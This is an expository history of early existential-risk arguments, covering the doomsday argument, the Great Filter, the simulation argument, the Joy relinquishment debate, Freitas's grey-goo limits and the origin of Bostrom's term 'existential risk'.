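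Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver attacked the doomsday argument in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1998, and Bostrom replied there in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. They thought a single observation was far too small a sample to matter much, but one ball drawn from an urn can matter a great deal. They also calculated that if you treat every possible total population as equally likely, you can make the expected population as large as you like by including larger totals. Bostrom objected that, by this logic, people frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by considering larger possible populations. He insisted that the initial probability must come from assessing actual threats, such as nuclear war, germ warfare, self-copying machines and meteors.

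This is a good reply, but it concedes that the starting figure has to come from studying threats, so nobody can use the doomsday argument to avoid studying them. The starting figure also greatly affects the result. The same factor of 500 raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 33%, but a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 0.5%. Some presentations hide this by starting from roughly even odds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses one of them in *Reasoning about doom*, and complains that the usual formulations have so many problems that his students can hardly get to the interesting questions.

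### Which observers count?

Harder objections concern the group from which you should regard yourself as a random draw, which philosophers call the reference class. On the Extropians' list in August 1998, Hanson suggested "animal", "conscious mind" or "primate" as less biased choices than creatures like us. A wider class can weaken the argument because it may contain a great many observers who exist however long humanity lasts. If there are R of them, your being an early human is (R + 100 trillion) ÷ (R + 200 billion) times likelier on the smaller total. The example then changes as follows:

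| Other observers in the class | Factor favouring the smaller total | What a 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 96% |
| 1 trillion | 84 | 82% |
| 100 trillion | 2 | 10% |
| 10,000 trillion | 1.01 | just over 5% |

If the reference class includes every fish that has ever lived, the argument barely raises the probability of early extinction. Including fish seems odd because they don't think about their birth rank, but including only people who have thought about theirs also seems arbitrary. In 2002 Bostrom admitted that the theory could not yet settle such questions.

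The existence of intelligent aliens would also affect the doomsday argument. Bostrom imagines that you know of a million civilisations that will each contain 200 billion people and a million that will each contain 200 trillion. The large ones contain a thousand times as many people, so before you know your birth rank, you should think yours is a thousand times likelier to be large than small. Learning that you are among its first 200 billion members cancels that factor, making the two sizes equally likely. This works only if you know the proportions of large and small civilisations. If you only suspect that aliens exist, the doomsday argument gives you a reason to think that more of their civilisations die out early than you had supposed.

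If the class is narrowed to exclude posthumans, a small total might mean only that people had turned into something else. Hanson made this point on the list, saying that the argument suggests "change" and not necessarily "doom". Bostrom suspected this reading was viable, but he warned that it was a problem for anyone who hoped to survive personally into the posthuman world. He presumably meant that such a person would spend nearly all of a very long life as a posthuman, and so should be surprised to find themselves still in the first few human decades.

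### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption is the idea that your own existence is evidence that many observers exist. Bostrom's 1996 paper illustrates it well with an example. An experimenter puts 303 sleeping people into four tall buildings. Three buildings hold 100 people each, one to a floor, and the fourth holds three, on its lowest three floors. The experimenter rolls a four-sided die to choose a building and wakes everyone in it.

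You wake up in a windowless room. Since 300 of the 303 people went to sleep in the full buildings, you should be 99% sure that you are in one. Then you learn that you are on the second floor. Someone reasoning as in the doomsday argument would start from 75%, the chance that the die picks a full building, and lower it to 8%. Bostrom started from 99% and lowered it to 75%. He added that an experimenter who offered bets to people convinced by Leslie would make a steady profit.

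In the example of the two human totals, the assumption makes a total of 100 trillion people 500 times more likely because you exist. Your early birth rank then makes it 500 times less likely, so you end up with the 5% you started with. According to Bostrom's annotated bibliography, *Preprint archive*, several writers had this idea independently, and the philosopher Dennis Dieks was probably the first. Bostrom thought Hanson had also committed himself to the idea in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), where Hanson called the doomsday argument thought-provoking but unpersuasive.

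Leslie rejected the self-indication assumption. Suppose God tosses a coin once, making ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Leslie thought that a person who finds themselves alive should still consider heads and tails equally likely, because nobody could have found themselves not existing. Bostrom raised another difficulty. Suppose two theories of the universe fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. The assumption implies that the theory with more observers is almost certainly right, so a philosopher who accepts it can tell physicists to cancel their experiments, which seems presumptuous.

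In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002), the physicist Ken Olum accepted this consequence and used the assumption to escape the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković replied in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* (2003) that his defence failed, but they thought one could consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument. Bostrom had spent years defending the doomsday argument against bad objections while he looked for a better one, which can make his position look contradictory. In 2002 he wrote that the argument might be theoretically sound but that some of the conditions for applying it to our own case were not met.

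### The Great Filter

Hanson's own argument started from a fact about astronomy. He posted parts of it to the Extropians' list from August 1996, and the fullest version is dated September 1998. There, Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, set out the path from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
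3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. A colonisation explosion

Hanson expected any species that could travel between the stars to do so. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few willing settlers would be enough even if everyone else stayed home. Settlers might turn asteroids into solar collectors or take whole stars apart, and astronomers should be able to see the results. But astronomers can explain planets, stars and galaxies very well as dead matter. Hanson concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has given rise to such a species. At least one step on the path from dead matter to settling other stars must be extremely improbable, and he called whatever makes the whole path so hard the Great Filter.

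If none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars has visibly produced a civilisation that spread, a star's chance of producing one must be around 1 in 10²¹ or lower. If the steps up to our stage had a combined chance that small, the absence of visible civilisations would give us no reason to worry about our future. If their combined chance were 1 in 10¹⁵, only about one in a million civilisations at our stage could go on to spread. Hanson therefore thought that anyone who believes intelligence evolves easily has to be pessimistic about what happens next.

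Hanson guessed that most of the filter lay in biology. In one rough calculation he divided it among eleven steps, nine of them hard steps in evolution, and gave each an average chance of one in a hundred of being passed. That still left humanity with only about a 1% chance of avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonisation, though he stressed that the steps need not be equally difficult.

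One objection is that evolution on Earth doesn't look that difficult. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) asked why a step that should take trillions of years would happen here in a few hundred million. He found the answer in Carter's work, which Bostrom (2002) explains with a fairy tale in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*. Each suitor in an endless line has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, or he loses his head. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open.

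Almost every suitor fails. Hanson calculated that in the rare successful attempts, the two easiest locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, the middle one takes 0.20, and the two hardest take 0.24 each. The 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour lock in these attempts because suitors who spend longer on it die. We are like the successful suitor. However long a hard step normally takes, it must have happened fast enough on our planet for us to be here, so we can infer little about its difficulty from its speed. This reasoning undermines Carl Sagan's argument that life must be highly probable because it appeared on Earth as soon as conditions allowed.

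### Why finding life would be bad news

In August 1996 David McKay and colleagues reported possible traces of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars, a claim most scientists now doubt. Hanson saw that confirmation might be a bad sign, because if life had started separately on two planets orbiting the same star, the early steps would have to be fairly easy and more of the filter would have to come later. If life had started once and travelled between the planets on rocks, we would learn much less.

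Finding more advanced life would be worse news, and in 2002 Bostrom said multicellular organisms would be especially depressing because they would rule out several more of the candidates in our past. Radio signals from another civilisation would show that every step up to our own could be fairly easy, and Hanson thought the news would be worse the nearer the source. Finding no signals would therefore be reassuring, which he offered astronomers as an unusual reason to keep searching. Bostrom made the same case to a wider audience in *Technology Review* in 2008, saying he hoped the search would find nothing.

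The argument should persuade us only if the empty sky is surprising. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that it isn't. (The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the absence of visible aliens.) Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each step needed to produce one, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. The paper's simplified example has nine steps, each with a best guess of 10%, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Multiplying these together gives 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But if each probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 20%, the chance of an empty galaxy is about one in five.

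The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how life begins. After taking the silence into account, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85%. If that is roughly right, the silence gives us little reason to expect disaster ahead. Bostrom took a milder version of this view in 2002, writing that biologists knew of enough improbable steps in our past for the filter to be behind us. Neither reply removes the worry about Mars, because independent life there would still show that one of the most uncertain steps was easy.

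The self-indication assumption treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers like you, so it favours a universe in which many civilisations reach our stage. Since we see no sign of them, nearly all of them must fail to spread. Katja Grace drew this conclusion in 2010. Someone who uses the assumption to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion therefore has a stronger reason to fear the Great Filter.

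### The simulation argument

Bostrom added another indirect argument, which he had drafted by 2001. Posthumans might have enough computing power to run very many detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people inside. If so, at least one of the following is true:

- Almost no civilisation like ours reaches the posthuman stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of these simulations.
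- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman and then runs a million simulations of its own past. Simulated histories would outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. To avoid concluding that you are probably simulated, you have to suppose that almost no civilisations become posthuman, or that almost none of those that do want to run the simulations. Bostrom called this pessimistic, because it rules out many of the futures people hope for. But extinction is only one way of never becoming posthuman, and the argument gives no reason to think it more likely than permanent stagnation. The argument also assumes that computers can support conscious minds. Leslie doubted this, so he could reject the argument at the start.

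### From the total to particular dangers

In September 1996 a member of the Extropians' list called Hara Ra wondered whether the filter lay ahead, and mentioned ruthless artificial intelligences and a vicious kind of grey goo. Hanson replied that if it did, we had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonisation, and people should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". He recommended Leslie's book for a list of such scenarios. In his 1998 essay he argued that the absence of visible alien civilisations was a reason to protect ecosystems, take care with physics experiments, and build sealed habitats where a few people might outlast a catastrophe. The essay gave ecologists and particle physicists a shared concern, because each worked on something that might turn out to be the filter. In the acknowledgements Hanson thanked Carter and Leslie, along with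 Bostrom, Sandberg and other members of the list.

The arguments gave these people a common question but little help in choosing among the dangers. Suppose the 5% in the doomsday example consists of 3% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered viruses and 1% for everything else. If each would end humanity at about the same total number of people ever born, the argument raises their probabilities by the same factor. The 96% then divides into about 58% for nuclear war and 19% for each of the others. All three look far more urgent, but nuclear war is still three times as likely as the viruses, so the argument gives no reason to move money from one to the other.

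If most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us, some dangers are more likely candidates than others, because a filter must stop nearly every civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), an account of Bostrom's article, gives the sack of Rome as an example of a disaster far too small to be the filter. Europe recovered in about a thousand years, a short time for a civilisation that might last for millions. Asteroids are also poor candidates, since they strike at random and some civilisations would surely escape or deflect them. A superintelligence that killed its makers is a poor candidate too, because it would probably spread through space itself, and astronomers would then see its work. A better candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers before leaving its planet and almost none survives. That would be hard to guard against, because many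 of the civilisations that failed must have seen the same lack of life elsewhere and taken the obvious precautions.

But a danger can be a poor filter and still be likely to kill us. A 90% chance of extinction would reduce the number of expanding civilisations only by a factor of ten, which is tiny compared with a factor of 10²¹. So we can't infer from the empty sky whether our own risk is 1% or 90%, the range in which most practical decisions fall.

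Selection effects are more useful when researchers apply them to one danger at a time. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. We can't find a catastrophe in the Earth's recent past if it would have prevented us from existing. Researchers who count past impacts or eruptions will therefore tend to underestimate how often the worst ones happen. Craters on the Moon are a better guide to impacts, since a large impact there would not have stopped us from evolving. To correct the underestimate, though, researchers have to know how deadly each kind of event is, which takes the same geology and astronomy as a direct estimate.

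Bostrom used both methods in 2002, but for different claims. He cited the indirect arguments when he judged the total risk to be substantial. He relied only on direct considerations when he claimed that the most serious dangers come from advanced technology, and he called it an open question whether the indirect ones gave any further support.

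## Should dangerous technologies be given up?

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine ran a cover story on the dangers that the Extropians had been discussing by email. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He concluded that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, an approach he called "relinquishment".

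Joy agreed with the transhumanists about how powerful these technologies would become, so they couldn't dismiss him as uninformed. His article also reached far more people than their mailing list did. Six months later, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, was still introducing it to newspaper readers as a choice between *Star Trek* and *Terminator*. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers futurists had warned of for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Transhumanists had feared needless prohibition as well as extinction, and their own warnings were now encouraging people to demand a ban.

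### Joy's argument

Joy took much of his evidence from enthusiasts. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and was impressed mostly by its promises. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book on machines more intelligent than people, and he later read Hans Moravec on robots that would succeed humanity. Joy had assumed that these technologies were far away, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by about 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which might be enough for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described.

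Joy compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons. A government needs rare materials and large plants to build a bomb, but he thought that someone who wanted to make a lethal virus or a self-copying machine would need little more than knowledge and ordinary equipment. The virus or machine would then multiply, so a tiny release could do as much harm as an arsenal. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A lone fanatic may also lack a government's usual fear of retaliation.

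Joy cited John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. He considered Drexler's active shields but feared they might attack the biosphere as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought the only realistic option was to limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspectors to verify these limits, including in commercial laboratories, and scientists to adopt a code of conduct that forbade work on weapons of mass destruction.

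His best precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly ran an enormous programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its plants and killed more than sixty people. Even so, no state has used biological weapons on a large scale since the treaty. A ban that works this well is worth having for most weapons, but it might not be enough for a weapon that can kill everyone after a single release.

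### The case against relinquishment

Max More answered Joy in the essay "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". He argued that relinquishment would not work, because some governments and groups would carry on in secret, and that enforcing it would take worldwide authoritarian control. He also thought relinquishment was wrong, because people would die of diseases that the forbidden research could have cured.

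Kurzweil made similar objections, but added that nanotechnology is not a single thing that a government could stop. Engineers reach it through thousands of small improvements in chemistry, medicine and electronics, most of them useful and harmless. He also asked readers to imagine describing nuclear weapons to people two centuries earlier. Those people would have thought it mad to take such risks, yet few people today would want to return to their short, poor lives. This argument is weaker than it looks because of the selection effect that Bostrom described for natural disasters. If the risks had ended in extinction, nobody would be here to regret taking them.

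Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the computer virus, an artificial program that copies itself, which programmers have kept under control without giving up computers. Critics replied that computer viruses seldom kill anyone. He answered that people release them more casually because they are rarely lethal, and that defenders would work much harder against a lethal threat. That may be so, but defenders of computers learn from the attacks that get through, and if the threat were lethal, those attacks would kill people.

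Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild. In October 2005, he and Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that scientists should not have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, doubted the forecasts themselves. In the 1950s, futurists predicted that every home would have a nuclear power plant, which would end power monopolies and even cities, while pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Brown and Duguid thought both sides had considered only the machines and forgotten the protests, laws and institutions that shape how people use them. Their reply is a good reason to distrust Joy's dates, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself, since Joy was trying to provoke the kind of social response they said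 he had left out.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle make the most compact argument against Joy. They argue that attempts to block research will fail, and that these attempts will mainly slow down the responsible groups who would have built the defences. If both premises are true, relinquishment makes the world more dangerous. The second premise depends on how governments write the ban. A ban on only free-living replicators, for instance, would leave people free to work on sensors, filters and vaccines.

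### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute had begun to draft rules for nanotechnology more than a year before Joy's article. Drexler, Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999. One of them was Greg Burch, the lawyer who two months later declined to tell the Extropians how a simple replicator might destroy an ecology. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to buy insurance, so that careless ones would pay more. Version 3.7, from June 2000, includes these design rules:

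- Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Devices should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
- Designers should program an expiry date into each device and route its control signals so that its parts cannot work separately.
- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan.
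- Replicating systems should leave records by which people can trace them.

The rule about encryption is the cleverest. Living things evolve because an organism with a small copying error often still works. If one wrong character turns the entire blueprint into nonsense, copying errors produce no working variants for natural selection to favor.

These rules deal mainly with accidents, since anyone who wants to destroy the biosphere will ignore them. The drafters relied on economic pressure. They proposed that only people who accepted the Guidelines should get advanced manufacturing tools, while almost everyone could buy the finished products. Their precedent was the American guidelines on genetic engineering from the 1970s, which private laboratories followed voluntarily.

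The Guidelines do not endorse a treaty, on the grounds that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. But voluntary rules have the same weakness. If 99.99% of developers follow the Guidelines, the remaining 0.01% can still build a replicator that survives in the wild. The drafters needed to show that rules would leave the responsible majority better prepared to stop the others, and that required defences.

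In a later version of the rules, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) agreed with Drexler and Phoenix that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators, but thought that sophisticated terrorists might build them, with considerable difficulty. He therefore favoured research on an artificial immune system. He admitted that skilled attackers could turn such a system against itself, which was close to Joy's original objection, but thought it was still worth having, just as people are better off with an imperfect immune system than with none.

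### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how much time defenders would have. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) cited Joy's article as one reason for the analysis. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) The Foresight Institute, in *thinking about nanotech accidents*, asked people coming to its next gathering to read the paper first. On the Extropians' list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, said he had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities.

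The smallest machine Freitas thought could turn living matter into copies of itself would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh about as much as the smallest living cells. It would copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If the machines were mostly carbon, the world's 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them. Each machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, so starting from one, their number would have to double about 109 times, which would take about three hours. Freitas assumed slightly faster growth and got just over two hours.

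The machines would also have to travel. Carried by wind averaging 10 metres per second, they would need almost a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. Distance therefore gives some protection against an accident but very little against a well-organised attack.

Heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of these machines gives off about 100 megajoules, Drexler's estimate for methods that don't try to save energy. If the machines worked too fast, they would boil or burn their own food. Half of the heat comes in the last doubling, when they eat the second half of the biosphere. Freitas treated the Earth as a simple body that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, with a normal temperature of 8 °C, and calculated how short the last doubling could be:

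| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known result is that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier for satellites to find. The 20 months seems to cover only the last doubling. Freitas wrote elsewhere in the paper that the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, so by his reasoning defenders would have more than three years.

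The last column covers Drexler's suggestion that very efficient machines might one day give off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the warning to hours. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably waste energy. He was probably right about early machines, but the 20-month figure depends on this guess about engineering.

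Freitas also considered self-replicating machines that would float in the air, run on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and block out the sun. Starting from a single machine, this "gray dust" could dim sunlight by 1% in 1.85 days and block it completely about three and a half hours later. He thought improved dust monitors could detect it much earlier. To remove it, he proposed launching 88 kg of tiny robots from each of a million sites. They would carry a net covering the whole Earth, which would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere. His calculations are careful, but the plan works only if people have built and stored about 4 × 10²² defensive robots before the attack.

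A deliberate attacker could also build up a large population of machines slowly, then order them to stop copying themselves and start killing. They would give off little heat until it was too late. To guard against this, Freitas imagined robots that would inspect almost every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

Freitas recommended infrared satellites, a long research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators. The moratorium meant relinquishing one narrow kind of machine, which Joy would presumably have supported. They disagreed about the defences. Later that year Joy objected to any "nanoshield" of the kind Freitas had in mind, and he had already argued that a shield could be as dangerous as the thing it was meant to stop.

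### Differential technological development

Bostrom, who thanked Joy for discussions in his 2002 paper, thought bans on the most dangerous technologies would be broken. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent governments with limited surveillance. Prevention is even harder when the technology needs no rare materials or big factories. A few violations hardly matter for some dangers. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few companies go on making chemicals that destroy it. But a single violation could be enough to cause disaster if the technology is a replicator that lives in the wild. If a thousand laboratories could each build one, and each had only a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban, the chance that they would all obey is about 37%.

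A permanent stop to progress would also be a disaster by Bostrom's own definition, but the argument about leaks doesn't depend on that.

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, people would build defences before many independent powers could attack. He also favoured technologies that help against many dangers at once, including surveillance and ways of making people more intelligent. He conceded that dictators could use surveillance too, and wanted citizens to be able to monitor the surveillance agencies.

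Delaying a dangerous technology until defences are ready avoids part of the problem with bans. Imperfect enforcement defeats a ban meant to last for ever, but a delay may be good enough if it holds until the defences are in place. It has to slow whoever is closest to building the weapon, though, because slowing the most careful laboratories achieves nothing if a reckless one is ahead of them.

It also assumes that people can tell protective research from dangerous research. Bostrom's own example shows how hard this can be. Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work in 2001. Their findings could help someone design a better smallpox vaccine or a deadlier smallpox virus. Masks and sensors are easy to classify, but basic biology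 often isn't, and Joy was worried about basic knowledge.

The overlap between attack and defence is even greater in nanotechnology. Freitas's defensive robots would be about as sophisticated as the machines they hunted, so no one could build them before the general technology existed. At best, a few trusted groups could develop it first and deploy the defences before it spread. Bostrom wrote that research which helps attack and defence equally is still an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" do it. He did not explain who "we" are, and every government with such a programme is likely to consider itself responsible.

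### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom applied his principle most boldly to superintelligence, which he wanted to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If it came first and went well, it could advise on policy and quickly design defences, which would shorten the period when replicators existed without shields against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that if it is important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, nanotechnology would make that much easier.

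Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a friendly superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. The chance of surviving both is then 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if nanotechnology comes first and 76% (0.8 × 0.95) if superintelligence does.

But the calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying left its designers less time to get its goals right and raised the risk above about 33%, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. Bostrom had already described how a badly programmed superintelligence might turn the solar system into a calculating device, but in this part of the paper he did not discuss how hurrying could make such a mistake more likely.

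It is also unclear whether anyone could control which of the two came first. Faster computers help engineers with both. A superintelligence that sped up work on defences would also speed up work on weapons, unless its owners controlled who could use it. Bostrom claimed only that people can affect the rate of progress and "potentially" the sequence, and added that the extent depends on how we define "we".

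### Pre-emptive force

Bostrom recognised that a few countries might refuse to cooperate. He described a case in which a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. Experts can already see that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence, designs for the replicators are on the Internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He thought that in that situation someone would eventually release a replicator and destroy the biosphere.

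He proposed temporary limits on the use of assemblers, with thorough monitoring. A coalition would first try to persuade countries that refused, then pressure them, and as a last resort threaten or use force. He argued that a state that went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, because this would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The coalition should use no more force than necessary, and might owe compensation to the country's people. He wanted the public to discuss this in advance, since democracies find it hard to act against a danger nobody has seen, and the first disaster might leave no chance to respond.

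Real governments would not have the certainty that makes Bostrom's conclusion hard to resist in his example, where few people would let humanity die out to respect a country's sovereignty. Features such as small laboratories and common materials, which make a ban hard to enforce, also make it hard to know where to strike. In March 2003, a year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors later found no longer existed. Two rival powers could also each decide that the other was irresponsible. If both had nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent one existential risk could create another by starting a nuclear war.

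Bostrom's scheme is in some ways more coercive than Joy's. Bostrom wanted to restrict much less, and for a shorter time, but he was prepared to go to war to enforce the restrictions. Joy relied on treaties, inspectors and the conscience of scientists, and did not propose bombing countries that refused to comply.

### The Proactionary Principle

More disliked restrictions of both kinds, and in 2004 he proposed a general rule for judging them, the Proactionary Principle. He was arguing against the precautionary principle, which many environmentalists and some governments had adopted. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people who want to introduce a new technology to show first that it is safe. More's principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the technology. It also requires decision-makers to rely on science rather than public fears, to treat natural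 risks on the same basis as technological ones, and to count what people lose when a restriction prevents or delays something useful.

That last requirement corrects a real bias. When a regulator approves a drug that kills a hundred people, their families know whom to blame, but hardly anyone notices when it delays a drug that would have saved a thousand. Bostrom shared some of More's doubts about the precautionary principle. In a note to his 2002 paper, he wrote that the principle is wise at its core, where it tells us to act on our best current estimate of a risk, but that stronger versions, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become too simple. More's rule, which favors allowing new technologies, is open to the same criticism.

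The difficulty is greatest for the technologies that worried Joy. More would consider restrictions only if the possible harm was severe and had a significant probability, and he gave immediate threats priority over distant ones. Nobody can produce much evidence about a machine that doesn't exist, so its critics would usually fail to meet the burden of proof until someone had built it. But More also told decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value and to give extra weight to irreversible harm. By that standard, even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone could justify severe restrictions. More's principle can therefore support either side, depending on which clause someone applies first.

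## What did Bostrom's 2002 paper unify, and how?

Joy, Freitas, More and Bostrom disagreed about which technologies to restrict, and they had no agreed name for the outcome they all wanted to avoid. Leslie had written of "Doom Soon", and members of the Extropians' list had called it doom, a kill or a bona fide extinction. In 2001 Bostrom named the danger "existential risk". He also proposed a test for which disasters count, a ranking of their causes and a rule for acting on them.

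### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale. He first presented the work in April 2001 in Palo Alto, to a special interest group at the Senior Associates Gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. On 12 May he told the Extropians' list that he had put a presentable version online, and warned anyone going to the Transvision conference in Berlin that they would hear the paper again there. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the draft could become a Foresight white paper.

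The abstract changed between May and publication. The May version introduced nanotechnology and machine intelligence straight away and did not mention nuclear war. The published version puts "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" first, which would have helped readers who had never heard of grey goo. In a note, Bostrom added that he had written his advice on defence budgets before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he wanted.

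The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002. Oxford's repository lists it as peer reviewed. But the journal belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, and because the referees were anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether any of them were sceptical of transhumanism.

The copy on Bostrom's own website gives his affiliation as Oxford, which could mislead a reader about where he wrote it. Otherwise it differs little from the journal's PDF. The definition, the four classes, the ranking and the probability estimate are identical, and both versions list 104 references. The website copy uses a "fatal car crash" instead of "death" as an example of a personal risk, and gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as about 16 kilotons instead of 2.

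### The origin of the term

A brief search found no dated use of "existential risk" in this sense before the message of 12 May 2001. In the Foresight notice, Bostrom referred to "what I call 'existential risks'", so he evidently regarded the term as his own. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he still described the notion as new and cited his 2002 paper for it. Bloom, Pace and colleagues, in *Existential risk*, also credit the 2002 paper with introducing the term, but that date is about a year too late.

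The term "existential risk" may have been easier to accept because people already used "existential threat". According to the wiki *Timeline of existential risk*, the older phrase began to spread during the Cold War, between about the 1960s and the 1980s, and became much more common in the 1990s. Philosophers had also long used "existential" for the choices that shape a person's life, so someone may well have written "existential risk" earlier with a different meaning.

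### The grid

Bostrom started by sorting all risks into six kinds, based on how many people a risk would affect (its scope) and how badly it would affect each of them (its intensity).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

Bostrom's use of "terminal" covers more than death. For one person, it includes permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, because they destroy the person's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For a group, it includes permanent enslavement. Applying the same idea to humankind gives both halves of his definition of an existential risk: the destruction of intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. The analogy is weaker at this level because humankind has no shared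 plan comparable to a prisoner's idea of the life they wanted.

To place a risk on the grid, people also have to ask whether humanity could recover from it, a question that a list of dangers can leave open. Leslie had listed the loss of the ozone layer as a threat to human survival, whereas Bostrom used a thinner ozone layer as his standard example of a global risk that people could endure.

Bostrom's third dimension of risk was probability, by which he meant the best estimate available at the time. The first atomic bomb test therefore counts as an existential risk, because some physicists feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although we now know that it couldn't have. This definition also let him include technologies that might never work. Someone who was 90% sure that Richard Smalley was right that assemblers are impossible would still have to consider the 10% chance that he was wrong.

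Beard and Torres identify two ways in which Bostrom's approach differed from earlier work. He treated threats together, whereas earlier writers had tended to study particular ones, and he was concerned with lost potential as well as with extinction and collapse. The first change is less original, as Asimov and Leslie had also written about many threats at once, but neither had a category that included both extinction and a surviving civilisation that had permanently stopped developing.

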